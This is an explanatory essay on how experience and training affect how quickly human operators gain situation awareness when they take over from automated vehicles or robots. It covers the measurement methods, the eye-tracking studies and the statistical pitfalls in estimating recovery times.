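# How Expertise and Training Affect the Speed of Situation Awareness in Human Operators

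## Situation awareness and the moment of taking over

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is in a scene, what it means for the task and what is likely to happen next. The term is used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It became popular through research on pilots and then spread to driving, medicine and the control of robots. Gaining situation awareness becomes a practical problem at a takeover, when a task, or one decision within it, passes from an automated system to a person. That person may have been looking elsewhere and has to work out what is going on before doing anything useful. Some people do this faster than others, and experience seems to be one reason.

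Suppose a delivery robot stops at a pavement crossing because a builder's skip is blocking the dropped kerb. It sends a request to a control room miles away, where an operator has spent the last few minutes on a different robot. When the video feed opens, the operator sees an unfamiliar street and has to decide whether the robot should wait, turn back or go round the skip on the road.

Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, set out the three-level model that most later work uses or criticizes. Perception is noticing the things that matter, which here are the skip, a van parked just beyond it, and a white light at the back of the van. Comprehension is understanding what they mean for the task. The white light means that the driver has selected reverse, and the only way round the skip runs behind the van. Projection is working out what will happen next.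 The van will probably roll back into the gap at about the time the robot gets there. An operator who gets no further than perception sees a free strip of road and sends the robot into it.

Endsley treats attention and working memory (what a person can hold in mind at once) as critical limits on situation awareness. If that is right, anything that lets a person manage with fewer glances or fewer items in mind should shorten the time to situation awareness, meaning the time a person needs in a scene before their understanding reaches a stated standard. For example, an operator who has seen many vans reverse will look for the reversing light, while someone who has not may look over the whole scene without noticing anything in particular.

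### Three people who take over

Much of the research is on drivers in automated cars. At SAE International's Level 3 of automation, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may do something else, but must resume driving when the car gives a warning called a take-over request. Before steering, the driver needs to know why the warning came, whether the neighbouring lanes are free and how fast the traffic behind is approaching. The driver can at least use the windows, the mirrors and the feel of the car, and may remember some of the last few minutes of the journey.

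The other two roles, remote assistance and remote driving, are performed by people at a distance, and the literature has used these names loosely. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of driving software into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a movement, and acting on the steering, throttle and brakes. In remote assistance, the vehicle uses the person's input only for sensing or planning and the automated system keeps control, whereas in remote driving the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators.

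Their example of remote assistance is a car that has misidentified a shadow or a road marking as an obstacle, so the assistant only has to indicate whether the car can drive over it. The assistant might even answer with a steering wheel and pedals, showing whether they would go around it or straight on. This is still assistance as long as the software treats those movements as information about the scene and not as commands, so the equipment alone does not determine which job a person is doing.

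A remote assistant seems to need only to identify the object and judge whether the proposed manoeuvre is safe, unless the answer takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions under which its makers designed it to drive. Shi and colleagues point out that when an assistant declares an area drivable, the vehicle may ignore an object it had detected there and so leave this domain. Outside it, the vehicle can no longer avoid collisions reliably. They hold that the assistant must then watch continuously, whereas watching is optional inside the domain. The operator who sends the delivery robot round the skip may be in this position. That operator can answer the request with one click, but needs projection to know whether the answer is a good one.

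A remote driver needs all three levels of situation awareness throughout the drive and has to get them through cameras and a network link. Some remote drivers drive the whole trip, with no automation to take over from. In event-based remote driving, an automated vehicle meets a situation it cannot handle, a remote driver steers it through, and the automation then resumes. That driver has to understand the scene from scratch, and well enough to control the vehicle's movement.

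These differences limit how widely a result applies. An experiment that times how fast drivers find the brake pedal may be relevant to remote drivers, but it is less relevant to an assistant who never uses a brake and whose most likely mistake is saying yes when the answer should be no.

### Out of the loop

Someone who steers a vehicle by hand works in a loop of looking, acting, seeing the effect and correcting. They also learn from correcting, for instance how well the tyres grip or how quickly a gap is closing. When automation takes over the acting, people tend to stop looking as well. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) lists the resulting out-of-the-loop problems as loss of situation awareness, complacency, fading skills, and a mental load that is too low or too high.

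A driver who looks up again does not regain situation awareness at once, because much of what a driver knows about a scene comes from having watched it. A glance is enough to see where a cyclist is, but not to learn that she has been drifting towards the middle of the lane for the last hundred metres, or that the car behind has twice tried to overtake. A driver who missed these events has to wait for them to happen again or infer them from whatever signs are still visible. A remote assistant may have no earlier understanding of the street to rebuild.

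In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates her argument. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often without adequate support, so a disproportionate share of the operator's tasks are awkward ones. The operator who supervises the automation must also be skilled, because an unskilled supervisor would not know what to look at or what to look for, and would be useless when the time came to take over.

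Remote control of robots has long belonged to this group of jobs. Sheridan, Fischhoff and Posner, in a chapter published by the National Academies Press, put deep-ocean robots alongside nuclear plants, aircraft and patient monitoring. In such work people step in rarely and at unpredictable moments, sometimes with only seconds or minutes to act. They have to absorb a lot of information quickly and draw fairly complex inferences from it, and a wrong decision can have very serious consequences. Because they step in rarely, they also get little practice, which is a problem if the job depends on skill.

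One of Lu's experiments suggests that drivers take over better if they start watching the road before they have to act. Forty-one drivers in a simulator approached zebra crossings in an automated car. In one condition, the car prompted them to monitor the road 12 seconds before the crossing, then issued a take-over request only if pedestrians stepped out, 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. In the other condition, the take-over request came without the earlier prompt. With the prompt, drivers looked at the road and then handled the takeover better, and they reported a lower workload. The experiment tested warnings, so it leaves open what training could do. But it does separate returning to watching the road from returning to controlling the car, which a single take-over request combines.

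### Acting soon and understanding correctly

Researchers often report takeover time, which runs from the request or failure to the person's first deliberate control action. This measure is easy to record but can easily be misinterpreted. Lu notes that some studies found takeover times as short as one second, which is too short for anyone to take in a traffic scene. In an experiment by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, which Lu cites, drivers could grab the wheel quickly while their situation awareness was still poor. Lu also cites a review of 129 experiments, which found that the urgency of the situation influenced how quickly drivers took over. A short takeover time may therefore reflect a driver's alarm as much as their understanding of the situation.

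In Lu's own experiments, 34 people watched clips of ordinary traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then placed the cars they remembered on a diagram of the road. Their grasp of how many cars there were improved with longer clips and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Knowing the number of cars requires little more than perceiving them, and the participants were already watching the screen, with no car to control and no phone to put down first. I would not treat 7 to 12 seconds as a fixed human value, and gaining situation awareness in a real takeover may well take longer.

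A further experiment, with 32 participants, added hazards. In some clips a car ahead slowed to a stop in the participant's lane, and participants had to choose between leaving the automation in control, swerving left, swerving right and only braking. After watching for 9 seconds, they chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous scenes. When the clip lasted one second, the hazard ahead kept them from checking the rear-view mirror. They were then less aware of the surrounding traffic, so a driver who swerves that quickly may not know what is in the next lane.

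People also cannot be relied on to notice that they are not ready. *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008) compared several ways of assessing drivers' awareness and found that the drivers' own reports did not match the other measures. Drivers seemed to have little sense of any gaps in what they knew. A training course could make people feel more ready, act sooner or be right more often without improving the other two. If judged only by takeover time, a course that just taught people to take the wheel sooner would look successful.

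### Novice, experienced, expert

A novice is someone new to the task, such as a driver who passed the test last month. An experienced person has done the task for many years, miles or flying hours. Expertise is judged by results rather than time on the task. An expert reliably does it better than most other people who do it, on some measure that resembles the real work.

Studies mix these criteria. Licence dates are easy to check, so researchers often sort drivers by years of driving and call the more experienced group experts, though only some of them may be. Drivers with more years behind them are also older and perhaps have milder habits, and someone who has driven the same quiet commute for two decades may have met few of the situations that an experiment presents. If such a group is no faster than the novices, that is weak evidence against an effect of expertise, because the group may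 have included few experts. Sorting people by measured performance avoids this problem, but if the test used to pick the experts is much like the test on which they then do well, the result follows from how the groups were chosen.

Experience is also specific to a task and machine. The two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents are an example. Boeing had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no additional training, but the aircraft contained software, unknown to those pilots, that could push the nose down. Years of flying the older models could not have taught them to recognise what that software was doing. Hollnagel and Dekker use the case to argue that training should sometimes extend what people can do, and that the field has too often used it to hold them to a prescribed routine. Similarly, a careful driver with twenty years' experience who is hired as a remote assistant is still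 a novice at that job on the first day.

### Whether the concept earns its keep

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. For example, an accident investigator might write that a driver who hit a stopped lorry had lost situation awareness. If the investigator's only evidence for this is the collision, the term just renames the collision and is then mistaken for its cause.

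Dekker and Hollnagel made the general case in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to trust automation too much, but the criticism also applies to situation awareness. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argue that no observation could prove such models wrong, and that people soon apply them to situations they weren't meant to cover. They recommend that researchers say less about uncertain states of mind and more about the characteristics of performance.

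Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness together with mental workload and trust in automation. They cite many experiments and argue that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-reports. They also reject the claim that these concepts are unfalsifiable. Most important here, they hold that situation awareness is distinct from performance. A driver who understands nothing may still avoid a crash because the road is empty, while one who comes to understand the situation fully may do so a second too late to respond.

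I think the reply succeeds if awareness can be separated from the quality of the decision, as it was in Lu's hazard experiment. Except in the shortest clips, the hazard did not impair people's ability to reconstruct where the cars were, yet many of them chose the wrong manoeuvre. Knowing the scene and choosing well were evidently different things. A critic could answer that the reconstruction task tested mostly perception, and that a defender can always blame a bad decision on whichever level of awareness the task left out. That objection is strong if researchers decide what counts as awareness after seeing the outcome, but much weaker if they set the standard beforehand and test it separately from the action. Time to situation awareness therefore means little without a stated standard.

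*Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, takes a third position, keeping the concept of situation awareness but arguing that systems lose it, rather than people. The distinction matters for remote work because much of what looks like slow or poor understanding in an operator may come from what the screen shows. If the delivery robot's camera points at the skip and leaves the van out of the picture, no amount of skill will let the operator see the reversing light. A study that compares novices with experts on one display therefore measures the people and that display together.

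## How the speed of understanding is measured

Takeover time measures how quickly an operator takes control, but it doesn't show what the operator had noticed by then. Similarly, a log of a delivery robot's requests would show to the second when the operator answered, but not whether the operator had already seen a reversing light.

*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator experiment that timed separate steps in drivers' responses to a take-over request. On average, drivers looked away from their other task after half a second, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and scanned the mirrors after about 3 seconds. Timing only the hands would therefore record a takeover before the typical driver had checked the mirrors.

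University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University ran a larger simulator study for the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). They recruited 97 drivers and analysed data from 87. Each driver sat through eight short automated motorway drives while watching a film on a phone, playing Tetris, reading a magazine, doing a puzzle, sipping water, pretending to eat popcorn or doing nothing. When asked to take over, they had to do so as soon as they felt ready and safe.

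At UCL, the mean takeover time was 4.3 seconds whether drivers had been watching the film or reading the magazine. But 90% of the drivers had put the magazine away, while only 15% had fully stopped the film task, and many took over with the video still playing. UCL stopped timing when the driver turned the wheel or pressed a pedal, whereas Loughborough stopped when the driver said "Ready to drive".

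The researchers also looked for signs of comprehension in how people drove. In one scenario, they timed how long drivers took to slow to 60 mph once they could see a 50 mph sign at roadworks. Drivers who had been doing nothing beforehand took 18.9 seconds on average at UCL and 2.6 seconds at Loughborough. UCL drivers who had been pretending to eat popcorn took less time, 14.4 seconds. A driver can understand a sign at once and slow down gradually, so this measure probably reflects the simulator and people's driving style at least as much as their understanding.

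### Asking people what they know

The most widely used direct test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks about the situation at that moment. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used questions of this kind with 31 people in a simplified aircraft simulator. (This is Tristan Endsley, not the author of the three-level model.) One of the participants' tasks was to keep fuel tanks within limits by switching pumps on and off. A perception question might be whether a certain pump is on. A comprehension question might be whether a tank is filling or emptying, which depends on several pumps at once. A projection question might be whether the tank will fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

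The score is the share of correct answers, overall or at each level. Smith and colleagues asked 18 yes-or-no questions at each stop, so someone who ignored the screen would still get about nine right by guessing.

Critics object that SAGAT relies heavily on memory, because people must answer from a blank screen. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people forgot where cars were while reporting their positions. They also cite several studies in which SAGAT scores correlated with task performance, so the scores seem to measure something useful.

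A single freeze, however, gives a score for one moment and doesn't show how long the person took to reach it. To measure that, a researcher has to stop the scene after different delays and see how the score grows. Lu and colleagues did this with the traffic clips described earlier. Each participant saw 24 clips of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Besides placing the cars, participants marked each one as slower than their own car, faster or the same speed. Every clip had a longer and a shorter version with the same final moment, and half of the participants saw each version, so a difference between the versions could not come from one final layout being easier than another.

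Errors about which lane a car was in stopped falling after 3 seconds. The error in the number of cars levelled off at 7 seconds and the error in their positions at 12. Judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. Speed may have taken longest because people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. Drivers need these speeds to project where other cars will be, so quoting 7 seconds from this experiment as the time to situation awareness leaves out most of projection.

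Participants who drove more often made smaller errors in position and speed. This is only weak evidence that practice matters, because the participants were all between 20 and 31, came from an engineering university, and had chosen how much to drive.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions participants while the task continues, with the displays in view rather than blanked. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, and the participant accepts it when they have attention to spare, then answers. The researcher treats the time taken to accept as a sign of workload and the time from acceptance to answer as the measure of awareness. Someone who already knows which side a cyclist is on, or exactly where to look, should answer sooner than someone who has to search the screen.

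SPAM measures how many seconds a participant takes to answer a question about one fact, which is not the same as the time needed to understand a new scene. The question is also an extra task and may draw attention to something the participant would otherwise have missed. This is a serious drawback when testing whether a driver would have thought of a hidden pedestrian unprompted.

Self-rating is the cheapest method. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people finish the task and then rate it on seven-point scales. A common way to combine the ratings is

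SA = U − (D − S)

where U is how well the person felt they understood the situation, D is how much it demanded of their attention, and S is how much attention they could supply. Because demand counts against the score, a busy junction can lower it even for a driver who knows exactly what is going on. And nobody can give themselves a lower mark for a hazard they never noticed.

Lu and colleagues asked participants after each clip whether it had been difficult and whether they had had enough time, though they did not use SART. Participants felt better about longer clips, but those who felt short of time were not reliably worse at placing the cars than those who felt comfortable. In a pilot study, seven people pressed the space bar once they felt they could safely take over, and they generally found 12 seconds enough. This measures how long people took to feel ready, which may differ from how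 long they took to gain situation awareness.

### Estimates from the eyes and body

All these methods need the person to answer something, which is awkward on a real road or in a busy control room. Smith and colleagues therefore tried to predict their participants' freeze-question scores from six kinds of sensor, which recorded brain activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and the skin's electrical activity. They judged the predictions by

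Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a person's actual score after one stretch of the task, ŷ is the score predicted by a model that has not seen that result, and ȳ is the average score. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing the average every time.

The result was 0.36 for the total score, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. Models trained on shuffled scores did worse, so the signals carry some information, but a control room could not rely on them to tell whether an operator had understood a scene. It would also be hard to use them to measure how long understanding takes, because Smith and colleagues summarised them over stretches of 20 seconds or more, and a takeover may be over by then. Because the model learns from answers to freeze questions, it can also learn the errors in those answers.

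Eye movements alone are easier to record and interpret, though they can still be ambiguous. In the Department for Transport study, between the request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, drivers looked at the rear-view mirror for an average total of a quarter of a second and at the road ahead for more than 21 seconds. The short time spent looking at the mirror may reflect poor awareness of the traffic behind, but the car was already in the slow lane and the drivers only had to change speed, so they had less reason to check the mirrors than someone who had to change lanes. In Lu's experiment, neither the frequency of mirror glances nor the share of time spent looking at the road was significantly related to how accurately people placed the cars, though only 21 participants had usable eye data.

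### Glances at latent hazards

A glance is more informative when the driver has a particular reason to make it, such as checking for a latent hazard. A latent hazard is a danger that has not appeared but can be predicted from visible clues, like a pedestrian who may be hidden by a parked van. The researcher marks where the pedestrian could step out and when a glance there would still be useful. A driver scores 1 for looking there in time and 0 otherwise, and the result is the percentage of hazards that drivers glanced at. If only tarmac is visible beside the van, a driver who looks there has probably predicted what might happen, which is projection.

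*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016) measured how long drivers need to regain situation awareness after taking over from an automated car. In a driving simulator, one group drove manually throughout. The others let the car drive for more than a minute while they did another task, and were told not to look at the road. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. The manual drivers detected nearly 40% more hazards than the drivers who had 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, who cite the experiment, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect hazards as well as the manual drivers did.

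This measure is much closer to time to situation awareness than a reaction time is. It has an explicit standard, the performance of someone who never stopped driving, and drivers started with little knowledge of the road because they were not allowed to look up. But the design can only identify one of the intervals it tests, so if 6 seconds is too short and 8 is enough, the true value could be anywhere in between. The result also applies only to the hazards, drivers and simulator in the experiment. Wright and colleagues later used latent hazards to compare experienced drivers with novices after a takeover, the most relevant comparison for expertise.

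Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues (2015), in *An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control*, ran a simpler version without driving. They showed experienced drivers 13 animated clips of about half a minute, each with one important latent hazard that never turned into an emergency. In about half the clips, a screen of words replaced the road for 5 seconds, and the participants read the words aloud. The clip then resumed 5 seconds further on. Depending on their group, participants had 2, 4 or 6 seconds between the road's return and the start of the hazard period. The researchers counted a glance only if it lasted more than 200 milliseconds.

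Participants in one hazard perception study had their glances recorded, pressed a key whenever they thought a hazard could develop, and described the hazards after each clip. Glances alone were not considered reliable, because the eyes can land on a place by accident or because something there is bright. If all three methods measured the same awareness, people who did well on one should have done well on the others. In the uninterrupted clips, the correlation between key presses and recall was only 0.37, and glances were not significantly related to either. Each method is prone to different errors. People may forget a hazard that never developed, notice it without thinking it worth a key press, or press the key because of a different car.

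With 2 seconds to spare, participants glanced at 47% of the hazards in interrupted clips and 60% in uninterrupted ones. With 4 seconds, they glanced at 59% and 62%, and Vlakveld and colleagues concluded that scanning seemed to recover within that time. But with 6 seconds, the figures were 52% and 69%, a wider gap than at 2 seconds. The researchers suggest that people may first continue scanning out of habit, then realise they have missed something and switch to slower, conscious searching. They also mention the small group size, which I think is the explanation to consider first.

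### When "no difference" is taken for recovery

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each driver meets one latent hazard. Of the drivers who have been steering all along, 80% glance at it. Of those who get control back 4 seconds before the hazard, 50% glance at it, and the share rises to 64% with 6 seconds, 72% with 8 and 78% with 12.

A researcher could decide in advance that awareness has recovered once the glance rate is within 5 percentage points of the manual drivers' rate, which here means 75%. That lies between the rates at 8 and 12 seconds, and a straight line between these two points gives

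8 + 4 × (75 − 72) / (78 − 72) = 10 seconds.

If the researcher allows a margin of 10 points, the target is 70% and the same method gives 7.5 seconds. The choice of margin affects the result, but readers can see the margin and dispute it.

An easier but riskier method is to compare each group with the manual drivers and take the shortest lead time with no significant difference as the point of recovery. The table gives the p-values from a standard test of two percentages on the same invented glance rates, for different group sizes. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

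| Drivers per group | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | 12 s | Apparent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 6 s |
| 100 | <0.001 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 8 s |
| 400 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | 0.49 | 12 s |

The drivers perform equally well in every row, yet the minimum time doubles from 6 to 12 seconds. With 5,000 drivers per group, even the 2-point gap at 12 seconds would be statistically significant, and drivers would appear never to recover.

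It is a mistake to treat a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that the difference is small. With 100 drivers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the loss at 8 seconds runs from −4 to 20 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no loss but also with drivers missing one more hazard in every five. A better rule is to accept a lead time only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a margin of 10 points, 400 drivers per group would be enough to accept 12 seconds but not 8, and 100 per group would be too few to accept any of the four lead times. Under this rule, small studies tend to give lead times that are too long, or none at all, which is the safer error when the result may become a limit for real cars.

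Vlakveld's results illustrate the problem. The 12-point loss at 2 seconds was significant with 42 people in the analysis, while the 17-point loss at 6 seconds was not significant with 20. Someone who looked only at significance would accept the smaller loss as real and dismiss the larger one. The apparent recovery at 4 seconds is also uncertain. With 22 people in that group, the reported effect size implies a confidence interval that extends to a loss of roughly 14 points, more than the loss found at 2 seconds. The 8-second figure from Samuel's experiment is open to the same doubt if "as well as" means only that the difference was not significant.

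The 7 seconds that Lu and colleagues give for counting cars depends on their threshold for statistical significance. They compared 15 pairs of clip lengths and, to avoid false positives, called a difference significant only if p was below about 0.003. People still counted better after 20 seconds than after 7, but the published effect size implies a p-value of about 0.005, slightly above the threshold. With the usual threshold of 0.05, they would have concluded that counting levelled off at 9 seconds.

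## Where experienced people look in a moving scene

When a remote operator opens a robot's video feed, their eyes stop on one spot in the street scene, usually for a fraction of a second, then jump to another. Researchers call the stops fixations and the jumps saccades. People see fine detail only near the point they are fixating, so where they look, and in what order, limits how soon they can read a sign or tell which way a pedestrian is facing. Experienced people may understand a scene faster partly because they look at the right places earlier.

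### What an eye tracker can show

Horizontal spread of search is how widely a person's fixations scatter from left to right. Researchers usually calculate it as a standard deviation:

spread = √( Σ(x − x̄)² / n )

where x is the horizontal angle of one fixation, x̄ is the average angle and n is the number of fixations. Suppose a driver fixates once straight ahead and once each at 10 and 20 degrees to the left and right. The spread is about 14 degrees. If the five fixations were only 2 degrees apart, it would be about 3 degrees. But a driver who looks at shop windows on both sides of the road can score the same 14 degrees as one who checks both side roads.

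A narrow spread of gaze can mean that the driver has noticed something. The University of Nottingham's *Current Research* page describes work in which people in dangerous driving situations made longer fixations and shorter saccades, and searched a smaller area. A driver who spots a child at the kerb and keeps watching her will have a narrower spread than one who never saw her.

Time to first fixation is the time between a hazard, or a clue to it, becoming visible and the driver first looking at it. Of the common measures, it is the most informative about speed. However, it does not measure how long a driver takes to gain situation awareness, partly because a driver may notice movement in peripheral vision without ever looking straight at it.

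Dwell time is how long the eyes rest on an object or region, either in total or during one visit. A long dwell is ambiguous. A driver who stares at a stopped bus may be struggling to work out why it has stopped, or may already know and be watching for a passenger to step out in front of it.

### Driving studies from 1972 to 2019

Mourant and Rockwell (1972), in *Strategies of Visual Search by Novice and Experienced Drivers*, tracked the eyes of six learners and four experienced drivers on real roads. The learners searched a narrower but taller area than the experienced drivers, looked closer to the front of the car, and checked their mirrors less often. The sample was very small, and learners who have barely driven may look at the road just ahead because they are trying to stay in lane.

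Crundall and Underwood's *Effects of experience and processing demands on visual information acquisition in drivers* (1998) compared sixteen drivers who had held a licence for about two months with sixteen who had held one for about nine years. Each drove for 20 minutes on several types of road. The experienced drivers scanned more widely on roads where traffic could come from more directions, while the novices adapted their search much less. The difference was clearest on a stretch of dual carriageway, where vehicles merge and change lanes on either side. Experienced drivers may therefore have learned when a wide scan is worth the effort, rather than just a general habit of looking around.

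More than forty years of such studies produced a list of supposed differences between novices and experienced drivers. Robbins and Chapman (2019), in *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience*, tested these differences by pooling the results. They found 18 studies, with 318 novices and 320 experienced drivers, and separated the groups at three years of driving. Thirteen of these studies reported enough data to pool on at least one measure. In the table, the intervals are in standard deviations, and a positive number means experienced drivers scored higher.

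| Measure | Earlier claim about novices | Pooled difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal spread | Narrower | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Vertical spread | Wider | −0.68 to 0.12 |
| Fixation duration | Longer | −0.44 to 0.03 |
| Number of fixations | Fewer | −0.13 to 0.46 |

The pooled result supports only the claim about horizontal spread. It differs from Mourant and Rockwell on vertical spread and from the common textbook claim that novices need longer fixations, but it does not show that novice and experienced drivers are the same on these measures. The interval for fixation duration is consistent with experienced drivers' fixations being shorter by almost half a standard deviation, and in the driving simulator and on-road studies alone they were significantly shorter.

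The result for horizontal spread is also less secure than it looks. Seven more studies measured it but did not report the figures needed for pooling. Of these, only Mourant and Rockwell's found a significant difference. The other six, with 239 drivers in total, did not, so the pooled average is probably too large. When Robbins and Chapman removed the pooled studies that used learners, police drivers or driving instructors, the interval ran from 0.01 to 2.22, which only just excludes zero. Part of the textbook difference between nov 

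ice and experienced drivers may be a difference between beginners and professionals.

Robbins and Chapman averaged each study's results across its road types, so their pooled analysis cannot show whether experienced drivers adapt their search to the road. If experienced drivers had a search spread of 5 degrees on an empty country road and 15 on a dual carriageway, while novices had 10 on both, the two groups' averages would be identical even though only the experienced drivers had adapted. The evidence for Crundall and Underwood's finding therefore still comes from individual studies.

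### Hazards in view and hazards behind something

Measures of gaze across the whole scene also don't account for what the driver needed to look at. Crundall, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Some hazards are more attractive than others*, thought this might explain why only some tests distinguish safe drivers from unsafe ones. They sorted the hazards in a simulator by structure before testing anyone.

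Drivers can predict some hazards from the behaviour of a road user already in view. For example, a pedestrian walks towards the kerb while looking at her phone, then steps out. The driver only has to keep watching her and predict her next move. Other hazards are latent, such as a pedestrian hidden by a parked truck, and drivers have to predict them from the surroundings.

Learners were slower to look at hazards in general and were particularly likely to miss those hidden by the surroundings. Latent hazards therefore best separate novices from experienced drivers. A moving person tends to attract anyone's eyes, but the edge of a truck does so only if the driver knows what can come out from behind it. In the delivery robot example, most operators would probably notice a van starting to roll backwards, but fewer would check the gap behind the skip for someone about to walk out.

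The experiment also shows that time to first fixation and dwell time are not interchangeable. Drivers with moderate experience looked at the hazards as early as driving instructors did, but then looked at them for longer than any other group. Only the instructors' early detection led to a difference in driving speed, and only for certain types of hazard.

### Better places or more from each look

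Experienced people might be faster because they choose better places to look or because they take in more from each look. Robbins and Chapman connect these possibilities to Findlay and Walker's model of eye movements, in which one process controls when the eyes leave a spot and another controls where they go next. Processing each spot faster should lead to shorter fixations, while knowing where trouble comes from should lead people to look at places that are not eye-catching.

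Novices' narrow scan on dual carriageways seems to come from a poor idea of what tends to happen there, rather than from steering and changing gear taking up all their attention. *Visual search while driving* (2002), by Underwood, Chapman and colleagues, tested this by removing the steering. Novice and experienced drivers watched videos filmed from a moving car, including stretches of dual carriageway, and indicated hazards while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers reasoned that if car control was the problem, the novices should now scan as widely as the experienced drivers. They did not, according to a researcher's account in Mind Hacks' *Experienced drivers perceive the road differently* (2008). *Exploring the ability to identify visual search differences*, by Konstantopoulos, Chapman and Crundall, likewise attributes learners' narrow search partly to not knowing where and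 when to look.

An experiment by Huestegge and colleagues, reported in *The Development of Hazard Perception* (2010), favours the other explanation. They showed traffic photographs to 20 experienced and 20 inexperienced drivers and split each response time at the moment the driver's eyes first reached the hazard. Both groups took about the same time to find the hazard, but the experienced drivers responded faster once they had looked at it.

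These results may differ because the two experiments set different problems. In a photograph, the hazard is already visible, so a quick search will find it and the viewer then only has to judge it. On a dual carriageway, a driver has to keep checking lanes that are currently empty, and a hazard behind a parked truck may not be visible until it is too late. Knowing where to look should matter most for latent hazards, and quick processing for visible ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying the kind of hazard within one experiment and splitting the response time as Huestegge and colleagues did.

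Pilots are a useful comparison because their instruments stay in fixed positions. Bellenkes, Wickens and Kramer (1997), in *Visual Scanning and Pilot Expertise*, recorded the eye movements of novice and expert pilots flying a simulator on instruments. The experts looked at most instruments more briefly but more often. They also adapted their scanning pattern more flexibly as the manoeuvre changed, and more often checked values that were supposed to stay constant. Student pilots know where the altimeter is, so having to search for it cannot explain their longer looks. The experts apparently needed less time to read each dial and used the time saved to look at the others. They were also better at choosing which dial to check next, much as experienced drivers adjust their scanning to the road.

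Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011) pooled eye-tracking studies from medicine, sport, transport and other fields, with 819 experts and 893 novices. Experts had shorter fixations, with more on relevant areas and fewer on irrelevant ones, and they reached relevant information sooner. Their saccades were also longer, which the researchers took as a sign that experts pick up more from outside the point of fixation. In a later review, Brams and colleagues (2019) list three proposed features of expert gaze: an efficient rate of search, selective attention, and a wider visual span, meaning the area a person can take in around each fixation.

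This pattern is much stronger than the one in driving. Part of the reason is probably that Robbins and Chapman could pool only measures of the whole scene, because studies defined the relevant areas in too many ways. An expert who makes more useful fixations and fewer useless ones may make the same number overall as a novice. The groups also differ. Drivers in their review counted as experienced after only three years of driving, a lower standard than the professional skill available in studies of medicine or sport.

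An eye tracker records only where the eyes point, so it would not detect a wider visual span. In *Driving experience and the acquisition of visual information*, Crundall (1999) suspected that eye tracking was missing such a difference, because drivers of different experience moved their eyes in much the same way while watching hazard videos. He showed the videos again and asked viewers to press a button whenever a small light appeared away from the centre. When a hazard appeared, everyone became worse at noticing the lights. The drop was steeper for experienced drivers but lasted only a split second, compared with more than two seconds for learners, a difference that gaze recordings might not show. At 30 mph, a car covers about 27 metres in two seconds, while the learner is barely aware of anything beside the hazard.

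### Looking without understanding

The novices in Huestegge and colleagues' experiment show a mild form of looking at a hazard without grasping it. They looked at the hazard as early as anyone else but did not respond for a while. Some of that delay may be caution, since a novice may see the danger but doubt that it counts as a reason to press the button. But if they spend most of the delay working out what the scene means, they will not always have enough time to do so in a moving car.

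After a road crash, it is hard to tell whether a driver failed to look or looked straight at the other vehicle without noticing it. British police recorded "failed to look properly" as a contributory factor in 39% of reported crashes in 2017, more than any other factor. That category can include both kinds of driver, because an officer who arrives after the collision has no record of where the driver was looking.

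Experience does not remove the problem. The University of Nottingham researchers describe "Saw but Forgot" errors, which seem to happen even after a driver has looked straight at an oncoming vehicle. The driver perceives the vehicle but forgets it before deciding to pull out. A driver who makes this error would still get full marks on a glance score. The error is also hard to tell apart from never noticing the vehicle, because in both cases the driver says afterwards that nothing was there. Distinguishing the two takes both an eye tracker and a question about what the driver remembers.

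Novices are more likely to misunderstand a hazard than to fail to look at it. A new driver can look at a parked truck for a full second and see something to steer round, while an experienced driver looks for half as long and sees a place where someone could be standing. Counting who looked at the truck would not reveal this difference. The next section discusses how memory supplies the experienced driver's interpretation.

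### What a fixed camera takes away

A driver at a junction can turn their head, check the mirrors and lean forward to see past a parked van. A remote operator using a camera fixed to the front of a vehicle can only move their eyes around the picture. Leaning towards the monitor does not help them see past the van, because the view depends on the camera's position.

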